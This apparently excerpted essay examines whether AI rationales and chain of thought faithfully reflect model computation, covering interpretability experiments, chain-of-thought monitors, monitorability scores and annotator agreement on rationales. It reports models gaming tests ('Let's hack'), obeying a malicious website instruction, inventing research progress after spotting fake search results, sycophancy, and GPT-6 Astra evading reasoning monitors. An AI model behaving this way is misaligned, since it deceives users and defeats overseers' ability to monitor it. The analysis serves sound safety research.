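ℓ is the layer under study. Each layer holds many numbers, so J is a table of such ratios, called a Jacobian. The researchers used it to find a direction in the internal state for each token in the model's vocabulary. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that a few of these directions can describe. In the layers where the J-space is active, it typically holds about 25 directions at once and accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity.

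This small part of the state strongly affects what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the model chose soccer. After they replaced the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered rugby.

The J-space also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, although neither word appeared in the text. In 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer to match 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in Opus 4.5 in the order a person would calculate them.

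These results weaken the claim that explaining and doing are entirely separate processes, since a model can use the same representations for both. But much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. If a model chooses its tone in conversation in a similarly automatic way, it may have no reliable way to report why.

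A model may also leave out something it could have said. In one test conversation, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research, and an auditor supplied fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. As the model read the results, the directions for "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent in the J-space. Its reply ignored the results and described invented research progress. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* that this internal activity is separate from the chain of thought that Claude shows to users.

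A training experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* challenges the sceptical argument more directly. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, although the researchers hadn't trained this behaviour directly. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

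Training a model on what it would say about its conduct can therefore change that conduct, so a sceptic cannot assume that training on rationales leaves the computation behind the response unchanged. But the experiment doesn't show that any given rationale is complete. The concept "honest" could influence a reply along with many other factors that the model never mentions.

The research also supports the idea that models use the reasoning they write before an answer, at least in mathematics. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but lost less accuracy when it could write out the steps. The researchers think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space.

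### How often researchers rely on faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues also surveyed how often researchers assume that reasoning text is faithful. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The papers dated from April 2024 to June 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted them into five levels:

| Level | How the paper treats reasoning text | Share |
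|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim about interpretability | 63.1% for levels 0 and 1 together |
| 1 | Mentions interpretability only in passing | See level 0 |
| 2 | Presents the text to people as an explanation | 15.2% |
| 3 | Uses a method that depends on the text reflecting the model's computation | 18.6% |
| 4 | Relies on the text for safety or deployment | 3.1% |

GPT-4o read excerpts of up to 12,000 characters, chosen partly because they contained words such as "interpretability" and "transparency". It had to identify claims that would become false if someone proved that reasoning text doesn't reflect a model's computation. By this standard, 217 papers, or 21.7 per cent, depended on faithful reasoning. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37).

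To check the results, an annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed to within one level on 80 per cent of them. This measure is generous because it counts a level 2 label and a level 3 label as agreement, even though the 21.7 per cent figure depends on the boundary between those levels.

GPT-4o also put 10 of the 100 papers in level 3 or 4 but the annotator didn't. Most of these used reasoning text as part of a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it made the model interpretable. If GPT-4o made this error at the same rate throughout the survey, about 100 of the 217 papers wouldn't belong in those levels, although it may also have missed some that do. The true share may therefore be well below 21.7 per cent.

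Under the survey's rules, training on human-written rationales doesn't by itself place a paper in the top two levels. Such rationales count as level 2 at most unless someone claims that they reflect the model's own computation. Researchers can therefore collect rules of thumb for a dialogue dataset to improve a model's replies without assuming that the model's rules explain those replies, which is the mistake that worries Barez and colleagues.

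### Whether the standard is too strict

People also give inaccurate reasons for their behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often give plausible explanations for their choices without knowing what influenced them. If we accept such explanations from people, it may seem unfair to demand more from a language model. Barez and colleagues give three replies.

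Defenders of this view first point out that in important matters we can check people's explanations against other evidence, such as official documents, whereas researchers often accept a model's reasoning without any check. This is a good reason to check that reasoning, but a weak reason to hold models to a higher standard than people, because models are in some ways easier to check. A researcher can run the same conversation a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human speaker.

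Their second and most persuasive reply is that people aren't normally trained to separate their thoughts from what they say, whereas training can teach a model to do this, even by accident. This overstates the contrast, since people learn to hide their motives in job interviews and polite conversation. But the reply applies well to dialogue data. A model that trains on annotators' reasons is like an employee whose manager grades their explanations on how closely they match a colleague's and doesn't ask how the employee made their own decisions.

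Barez and colleagues also argue that we may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person, which makes faithful reasoning a feasible technical goal. This reply gives researchers a reason to pursue faithful reasoning, but it doesn't show that they can achieve it, because they may not understand what they find inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues had satisfying results for only a quarter of their prompts, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed methods scale poorly.

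If people often misreport their own reasons, some annotators who write rationales will do so too. A worker on ProsocialDialog might decide at once to urge the speaker to get help, then pick a rule that seems to fit. The model would then learn from a rationale that doesn't accurately describe even the worker's reasons.

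## The view that an incomplete rationale is still useful evidence

A rationale that leaves out most of what caused a reply can still contain something a reader needs to know, for example that the model is agreeing just to please the user. Korbak and colleagues defend reading models' reasoning on these grounds. They compare that reasoning to the activity in a single layer of a network, which researchers study even though it is also an incomplete record.

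Like Lanham, they want an automated monitor to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely.

Incomplete rationales can still help a monitor find problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 replies and the user's opinion sways 100 of them. A monitor reads the rationales and flags 60 of those 100, but also mistakenly flags 45 of the other 900. A flagged reply then has a 57 per cent chance of having been swayed, up from 10 per cent before anyone read the rationales. For an unflagged reply, the chance is about 4.5 per cent. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while the absence of one only roughly halves the risk.

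Korbak and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think that when a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence that the model is safe. They are less worried about false alarms, because even a monitor that raises many of them can be useful if it's easy to have the model try again.

### Why the important part might appear in writing

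The main argument for this view is that models need written steps for hard tasks. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so a later layer can't pass a result back to an earlier one. The model can get around this by using text as working memory, because a result it writes down is fed back in at the first layer.

A simplified four-layer network, in which each layer performs one step of reasoning, can complete at most four successive steps before it has to write something. A problem with ten successive steps therefore needs at least two written intermediate results, such as after the fourth and eighth steps. Real models have many more layers and don't divide their reasoning so neatly, but the number of successive steps they can complete without writing is also limited.

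This argument shows that some of the information the model uses must pass through the text, but not that people can understand that information. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that complicate this expectation. When researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, some models solved problems they had previously failed. Models trained on corrupted reasoning also sometimes did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if a model answers better after writing a rationale, that doesn't prove its reasoning was in the words.

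Korbak and colleagues also argue that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Models that cheated in tests have written "Let's hack", and one that followed a malicious instruction wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". It is unclear how many such admissions were written because the model needed to write out its reasoning and how many were written out of habit. Habit is a weaker basis for oversight because further training could change it.

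Both arguments concern reasoning that developers don't grade. Developers reward only the final answer, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look respectable. Training on dialogue data with rationales, however, rewards the model for writing the approved reason. Korbak and colleagues warn that supervising reasoning directly may make it reflect less accurately how the model decides. A rule of thumb learned from ProsocialDialog is therefore probably weaker evidence than reasoning that nobody trained the model to write, even if the rule comes before the reply.

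### How far this applies to conversation

A current model can ask whether the overdose victim is all right without reasoning in writing first, so the argument from working memory is no reason to expect the model's rationale to contain the cause of that reply. The same applies to much of ordinary conversation, which is equally easy.

In harder conversations, at least some models may need to write out steps to reply. For example, a user with kidney disease might ask whether they can safely combine three medicines, and mention over several messages what they took and when. In MIRI's story, the dungeon master has to keep track of which characters know about the zombie.

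Even then, the part of a reply that needs monitoring may not be the difficult part. A model could work through the drug interactions in writing and then play down the danger because the user sounded anxious. It doesn't need written steps to play down the danger, so a monitor might see careful pharmacology and no sign that the user's anxiety affected the reply. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. For most conversation, the case for reading rationales depends on the model tending to write down what influenced it, and researchers can only find out how strong that tendency is by testing it.

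### How researchers measure monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a set of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as how well people can pick out features of a model's behaviour, such as harmfulness, whether by reading its reasoning or by other means. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) quotes this definition. OpenAI runs the tests on its own models and explains them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One model performs a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers check that answer against a separate label.

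| Test | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | The researchers add a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Only certain theorems can solve a mathematics problem |
| Outcome-property | A measurable property of the output | The model's code games the grading instead of solving the problem |

The score, called g-mean², depends on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The square of their geometric mean is simply their product:

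g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor in the invented example detected 60 of 100 swayed replies and correctly passed 855 of the other 900, so it would score 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. A monitor that flagged every reply would score 0 because it would pass none of those 900, and one that flagged half of all replies at random would score about 0.25.

The researchers also vary whether they give the monitor only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or all of these. OpenAI reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It says Guan and colleagues' original experiments showed the same pattern.

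The length of the reasoning doesn't fully explain monitorability, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the tests to a version of Google's Gemma model that drafts blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. This version wrote less reasoning than the ordinary Gemma on every test, but its monitorability was similar.

The trend is still discouraging for rules of thumb. A six-word rule like "You should look out for others" leaves a model little room to mention the user's opinion, mood or wording. But the tests measure reasoning that models write while performing tasks, so the trend may not extend to single sentences learned from annotators.

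Process tests are also hard to apply to conversation, because there are many valid ways to reach a good reply to the overdose message. Intervention tests are easier to apply. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues in testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with material from Scruples, a collection of real-life moral dilemmas people have described. OpenAI's version of the suite includes health questions, which are also close to what people ask a dialogue model.

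### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there.

OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also said that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

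Neither point is entirely reassuring. The system card also reports that Astra was harder to monitor at most reasoning lengths in tests where nobody told it to hide anything. The flags in the simulation came from a monitor, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed if Astra is harder to monitor. However, Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests.

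OpenAI traces most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. It thinks Astra is less likely to put its reasoning into words and has less need to, which weakens both of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. With reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models. When Astra wrote longer reasoning, most of the gap closed.

One exception was Patient Opinion, a health test in which the cue is apparently the patient's own view. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer reasoning tended to give a rationale that looked independent of the cue. But Astra's final answers mentioned using the cue more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness or legibility. A patient who read the reply might therefore learn about an influence that a monitor reading only the reasoning would miss. This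 is a good reason to examine the response as well as the rationale in conversations.

More recent reports also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over what it writes. These are indirect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that it will decline as models become more intelligent. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training can raise monitorability.

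### When reading the rationale makes a monitor worse

The middle view assumes that a partial record is better than none. An extra rationale would never make a perfect reader's judgements worse on average, because that reader could ignore any text that didn't help. But real monitors can be persuaded by a bad argument, so a rationale can make their judgements worse.

The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), described a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which this may have happened. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions, and 51 per cent when also given the full reasoning.

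OpenAI's account of the comparison doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have made the violations seem acceptable. The institute also warned that models from the same family can share blind spots. The result conflicts with OpenAI's average across its own tests, where access to reasoning helped. Developers therefore can't assume that reasoning will help a given monitor with a given kind of violation, and have to compare the monitor's performance with and without it.

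### Justification without causal explanation

People who monitor a model use its rationales as evidence about the model. A rationale can also help a reader decide whether a response is right, even if the rationale didn't cause the response. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. Similarly, "You should look out for others" can justify a response urging someone to call for help, even if the model reacted only to the word "overdose".

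To check the justification, a reader has to decide whether the rule is good, whether it applies to the situation and whether the reply follows from it. The reader can judge all three from the rule, the conversation and the reply, without access to the model's computation. A rule written after the reply can justify it just as well as one written before.

In a medical example from Barez and colleagues, a model might reach the correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medical knowledge. The explanation would be unfaithful, but it could help a doctor understand the diagnosis and check it against what is known about the patient.

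They also warn that doctors may trust such a model too much, and that its explanations could hide systematic errors. Suppose, to extend their example, that the training data contain few young patients with a certain disease. The model copies the diagnosis of a milder illness common in young people, and again supports it with textbook knowledge. Each explanation may be medically plausible, because the same symptoms fit both illnesses. A doctor who checks only whether the explanation makes sense will approve it. To find the error, the doctor has to ask what else could cause the symptoms, or someone has to compare the model's diagnoses across many patients.

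A justification also covers only the response it accompanies. The doctor who verifies one diagnosis has learned little about how the model will diagnose the next patient, so each response needs its own check. In conversation, that check is often weak too, because one rule can support many different replies and readers may prefer different rules. Two readers can therefore agree on what the model wrote but disagree on whether it justified the reply.

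### Concessions to the other two views

Supporters of the middle view agree with the sceptics that a rationale does not by itself explain the model's computation. They also have to accept that a rationale with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, especially when the reply was easy to produce. A large share of conversational replies are easy to produce, including most of those that a one-sentence rule would accompany.

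Skeptics concede that written reasoning is sometimes part of the computation and not just an account of it. When a model can't complete a task without written steps, reading those steps shows something about how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues accept this too. They recommend continuing to use chain of thought for communication and monitoring, and they think researchers should judge its faithfulness task by task.

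## Do annotators agree on rationales?

People often explain the same thing differently. In a hypothetical example, three annotators might each give a different reason why the message about the overdose is troubling: the speaker left a stranger in danger, people have a duty to report emergencies, or the speaker sounds guilty and needs support. If competent people give different reasons for one response, the data contain no single correct reason for a model to learn. A developer who scores the model against one annotator's rationale would then mark it down for giving another annotator's reason.

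Researchers estimate how often this happens by giving several people the same material and measuring how much they agree. Most of these measurements use material other than dialogue.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two annotators agree can be misleading, because they can agree by chance. If each accepts 90 of the same 100 rationales at random, they will both accept about 81 and both reject about one, so they will agree on about 82 per cent without having read any.

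Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this when there are two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the two careless annotators, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.82, so κ is 0. If each had accepted half of the reasons, pₑ would be 0.5, and the same 82 per cent agreement would give a κ of 0.64.

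Krippendorff's alpha, written α, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between annotators on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled randomly across items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. It can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that "casual" against "needs intervention" counts more than "casual" against "needs caution". An α of 0.49 means that annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance.

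Researchers have no fixed standard for how much agreement is enough. Kim and colleagues call an α of 0.49 good, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls 0.46 moderate.

### Agreement in dialogue data

The α of 0.49 measures agreement on ProsocialDialog's safety labels, not on the one-sentence reasons that the three annotators of each utterance wrote to justify them. Two annotators who choose "needs caution" count as agreeing completely, even if one chose it because a stranger was in danger and the other because the speaker may be traumatised. If both write that the speaker needs help but only one chooses "needs intervention", they count as disagreeing. Agreement on the reasons could therefore be higher or lower than 0.49.

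Researchers could use the dataset to measure agreement on rationales, since it contains 497,043 of them, three for each of about 166,000 utterances. Kim and colleagues also released the individual safety annotations to preserve disagreement among annotators. Their final labels reflect that disagreement too, with separate categories for utterances that possibly, probably and definitely need caution.

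The rules of thumb are harder to check. One worker chose or wrote the rule behind each reply, so there is no second worker's rule to compare it with. Three workers checked each finished conversation for incoherent turns and harsh replies. Kim and colleagues had 13.9 per cent of the conversations redone after the first check and 3.5 per cent after the second. These checks improved the conversations, but they don't show whether another worker would have based the reply on the same rule.

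*Probing Causal Common Sense in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study of unstated common sense, gives a more direct measurement for dialogue. Three annotators judged whether each of 100 model-written explanations of responses from 20 dialogues was valid. A valid explanation had to be relevant to the response, do more than repeat an earlier turn, and give a plausible cause. The annotators agreed on 73 per cent of the explanations.

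Correcting this for chance requires the rate at which annotators accept explanations. The nearest available figure comes from the full set of 2,000 explanations, about 31 per cent of which were valid, so the calculation has to assume that the sample of 100 was similar. The paper also leaves open what "agree" means. If all three annotators gave the same verdict on 73 per cent of the explanations, the result is:

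Chance agreement: 0.31³ + 0.69³ ≈ 0.36

Corrected agreement: (0.73 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.58

If 73 per cent is instead the average agreement between two annotators, the result is much lower:

Chance agreement: 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57

Corrected agreement: (0.73 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.37

The two results differ because they describe annotators who agree to different degrees. When three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. If all three agreed on 73 per cent of the explanations, pairs would therefore agree on 82 per cent on average, and the pairwise formula would also give 0.58.

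Corrected agreement also depends on the borrowed rate. If only 20 per cent of the sampled explanations were valid, corrected agreement would be 0.44 on the first reading and 0.16 on the second. The sample is small too, with five explanations from each of 20 dialogues.

The published version of the study doesn't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues dropped the agreement figure and counted an explanation as valid only if all three annotators accepted it, which left 26 per cent of a larger set of 6,000. This can't replace the 31 per cent in the calculation, which uses the rate at which one person accepts an explanation. The published version contains another 73 per cent, but this is the share of explanations that did more than repeat an earlier turn.

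Plausibility was the hardest of the three tests in both versions, with 36 per cent passing in the first and 37 per cent in the second. Zhou and colleagues consider it the most subjective because a response can have many plausible causes and different people will probably think of different ones. Their annotators only judged whether an explanation was acceptable. The uneven results of the pilot studies suggest that the annotators might have agreed less if they had written their own explanations.

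### Agreement on highlights

Highlights are easier to compare than sentences because every annotator chooses from the same words. One common measure, token-level F1, treats one annotator's highlight as the reference. Precision is the share of the other annotator's marked words that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the other annotator marked. F1 combines the two and, for a single pair of highlights, simplifies to:

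F1 = 2 × words both marked / (words the first marked + words the second marked)

Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number at least one marked. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets for evaluating models' highlights, counts a model's highlight as a match if its overlap with a human's highlight is above 0.5.

Suppose one annotator marks "overdose" and "didn't tell anyone" in the eight-word message "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone". The scores depend on what a second annotator marks:

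| Second annotator's highlight | Words both marked | F1 | Overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "someone overdose and didn't tell anyone" | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The whole message | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "saw someone overdose" | 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.25 |

An annotator who marks the whole message hasn't picked out any part of it, but can still get an F1 of 0.67. Kappa would be 0 in this case because, unlike F1, it corrects for chance agreement.

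*ERASER* reports human agreement for six of its datasets, none of them dialogue:

| Dataset | What the highlight supports | κ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | A verdict on a factual claim | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| e-SNLI | How two sentences relate | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MultiRC | An answer about a passage | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CoS-E | An answer to a common-sense question | 0.62 | 0.65 |
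| BoolQ | A yes or no answer from Wikipedia | 0.62 | 0.62 |

These figures probably overstate agreement. For e-SNLI, BoolQ and Movie Reviews, the researchers compared each annotator with the majority, which includes that annotator's own vote. If three people each tossed a coin to decide whether to mark each word, each would match the majority on 75 per cent of words, and κ would be 0.5 instead of 0. The inflation is smaller when annotators mark only a small part of a text, as they usually do in long documents. For the other three datasets, the researchers marked a few texts themselves (24 for FEVER) and compared their highlights with the existing ones.

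Some annotators also knew the answer in advance. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that workers on CoS-E saw the correct answer and marked the words that justified it. Their agreement measures how similarly people justify a given answer. People who have to find the answer themselves may agree less.

Hate speech is closer to the subject of ProsocialDialog, because annotators judge whether someone's words are harmful. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowdworkers label each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that justified it. They marked five or six words on average, in posts averaging 23 words.

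Later papers report agreement on this dataset inconsistently. Mathew and colleagues give an α of 0.46 when describing the labels, but *Learning to Explain* lists the same number as agreement on highlights, apparently by mistake. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an α of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. It also reports 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights on HateBRXplain, for which two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

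People therefore sometimes agree on highlights at least as much as on labels. The comparison within HateXplain isn't quite fair, though, because people highlighted only the posts that a majority had already considered hateful or offensive. Mathew and colleagues also couldn't always have the same person label and highlight a post, so some highlights justify a label that someone else chose.

Training annotators can raise agreement. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a paper on a multilingual hate speech dataset, reports that agreement on highlights increased after extra guidance sessions and another round of annotation. The sessions may have corrected misunderstandings. They may also have taught annotators a shared convention, such as always marking the slur, which would make the highlights more consistent but not a better record of why each person objected to the post.

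Annotators can highlight exactly the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), a study of the explanations in e-SNLI, two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Other annotators marked different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

### Comparing free-text reasons

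Zhou and colleagues asked several people whether a given reason was valid, a method that works for any free-text rationale. It measures whether people accept a reason they are shown, which is a weaker form of agreement than giving the same reason themselves. An annotator who wrote about the danger to the stranger may also accept another annotator's reason about the speaker's guilt.

The results also depend on who is judging. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset that separates mistakes from real differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled how the sentences in each of 500 pairs relate and gave a reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, without seeing who had written them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalysed these judgements and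 found that annotators typically accepted a reason about 90 per cent of the time. Who had written the reason made little difference, but some judges were much stricter than others. In the fitted model, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average accepts a typical reason 76 per cent of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average accepts it 97 per cent of the time.

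Judges may also reject a good reason because they dislike the conclusion. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. In dialogue, a judge who finds a reply too harsh might reject the rule behind it, even if they would accept the same rule behind a gentler reply.

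Automatic measures of text similarity don't need human judges. The simplest one counts shared words, which can be badly wrong for short rules. For example, "You should look out for others" shares two words with "You should mind your own business", which means the opposite, but none with "Never abandon a person in danger", which means much the same thing.

More advanced versions use a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied both this method and word overlap to the VariErr reasons. The average similarity in meaning was 52.9 per cent when all four annotators had chosen the same label and 48.2 per cent when they had chosen three different labels. Word overlap fell only from 35.1 to 32.0 per cent. Either the annotators' reasons were about as similar when they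 disagreed as when they agreed, or the measures missed much of the difference.

A researcher could instead check whether one reason entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Two reasons that entail each other are equivalent, even if their wording differs. This test could also show that "look out for others" and "mind your own business" conflict. But two good reasons for the same reply often neither entail nor contradict each other. "The stranger could have died" doesn't imply "The speaker feels guilty", yet both could lead someone to ask gently whether the stranger is all right. A researcher who counts only entailment as agreement will record these compatible reasons as a disagreement.

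Entailment is also hard to judge. The four VariErr annotators initially reached an α of only 0.35 when labelling it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had chosen sentence pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be higher. But a researcher who compares reasons by entailment may still measure disagreement about entailment as well as about the reasons.

An advantage of sorting reasons into categories instead is that people can do it consistently. *LiTEx* sorts reasons about sentence pairs into eight categories, such as a difference in word meaning, information the text doesn't mention, or knowledge of social norms. Two trained people sorted 201 reasons independently and agreed with a κ of 0.86. This shows that they could reliably recognise which kind of reason an annotator had given, but not that the annotators had given the same kind.

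The categories can be too broad. In dialogue, "You should look out for others" and "You should mind your own business" would probably both count as knowledge of social norms, even though they conflict. The categories can also be too narrow. *LiTEx* puts "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" under logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" under word meaning, although many readers would consider these the same reason.

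### The same label for different reasons

Several studies since 2023 have looked at annotators who choose the same label but explain it differently. They all use pairs of sentences instead of conversations, so their percentages may not apply to dialogue.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) present LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 reasons for the labels given to 122 sentence pairs. Each pair has at least ten reasons, all from the people who chose the labels. In one pair, the speaker in the first sentence is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators said that the sentences contradict each other, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. A third annotator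 saw no contradiction, because the same person might also complain about the summer heat.

The first two annotators would count as agreeing in a dataset that recorded only labels. But they understood the sentences differently, and might have disagreed if the speaker had disliked winter for another reason. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, about 13 per cent of the pairs, in which people chose the same label for very different reasons.

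*LiTEx* examined 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with three written reasons for the same label. In 613 of them (61.2 per cent), the reasons fell into more than one of its eight categories. The researchers had split some long reasons into parts, so one annotator could account for two categories, but this could explain at most 102 of the 613 cases.

The two studies used different criteria for deciding whether two reasons differed. Jiang and colleagues looked for reasons that relied on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, while *LiTEx* counted any change of category. The annotators' tasks also differed, because those working on e-SNLI had to explain a label they were given. Someone who defends a given label may choose the first justification that comes to mind, which could make the reasons more varied. So there is no single rate at which people agree on a label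 for different reasons, even for this one task.

The type of label also affects the rate. In e-SNLI, the reasons fell into more than one category for 78 per cent of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but for only 48 per cent of those labelled neutral. The obvious explanation for a neutral label is often that the first sentence doesn't contain the information. Many replies in conversation don't have one obvious explanation, which suggests, but doesn't show, that reasons for replies would vary at least as much.

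Hong and colleagues applied the same categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, where annotators explained their own labels. When all four annotators chose the same label, two of them gave the same category of reason 62 per cent of the time in LiveNLI and 76 per cent in VariErr. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement, which could be substantial because some categories are very common. For example, one VariErr annotator gave missing information as the reason 44 per cent of the time.

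Annotators also differed in the kinds of reasons they tended to give. On almost the same set of LiveNLI sentence pairs, one annotator relied on background knowledge of norms and typical causes in 54 per cent of their reasons, while two others did so in 20 and 16 per cent. A model trained on all the annotators' reasons, without labels showing who wrote each one, will learn a mixture of their habits.

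People can also give the same reason for different labels. One LiveNLI pair describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing agencies, then claims that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators pointed out that the text doesn't give this information, but one concluded that the claim might be true or false, and the other that it was false. Comparing only their labels would show that they disagreed but miss that they gave the same reason.

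Experts may not be able to fill in the reasons that annotators leave out. Linguists had already sorted most of the LiveNLI pairs by what they thought would cause people to choose different labels. When a member of Jiang's team did the same using the annotators' own explanations, agreement between the two sets of categories was low (α = 0.30). Some of the difference may come from how the linguists and the team member applied the categories, but the result fits Wiegreffe and Marasović's warning that explaining someone else's label may be guesswork.

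### Mistakes and legitimate variation

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In LiveNLI, six responses show that the annotator misread the sentences. A developer would want to remove such mistakes but keep explanations that are unusual but reasonable.

The second round of VariErr was designed to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if annotators rejected all of their own reasons for it on a second look. If annotators still stood by their reasons, the disagreement was legitimate. Annotators accepted only 88.6 per cent of their own reasons in the second round, even though they had written them carefully, spending some 26 hours on 500 pairs. At least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8 per cent of the reasons.

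The two standards can conflict. In one pair, the context is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". In the second round, the same annotator rejected this reason, perhaps after reading a colleague's point that the context gives only the lowest price. VariErr therefore treats the label as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

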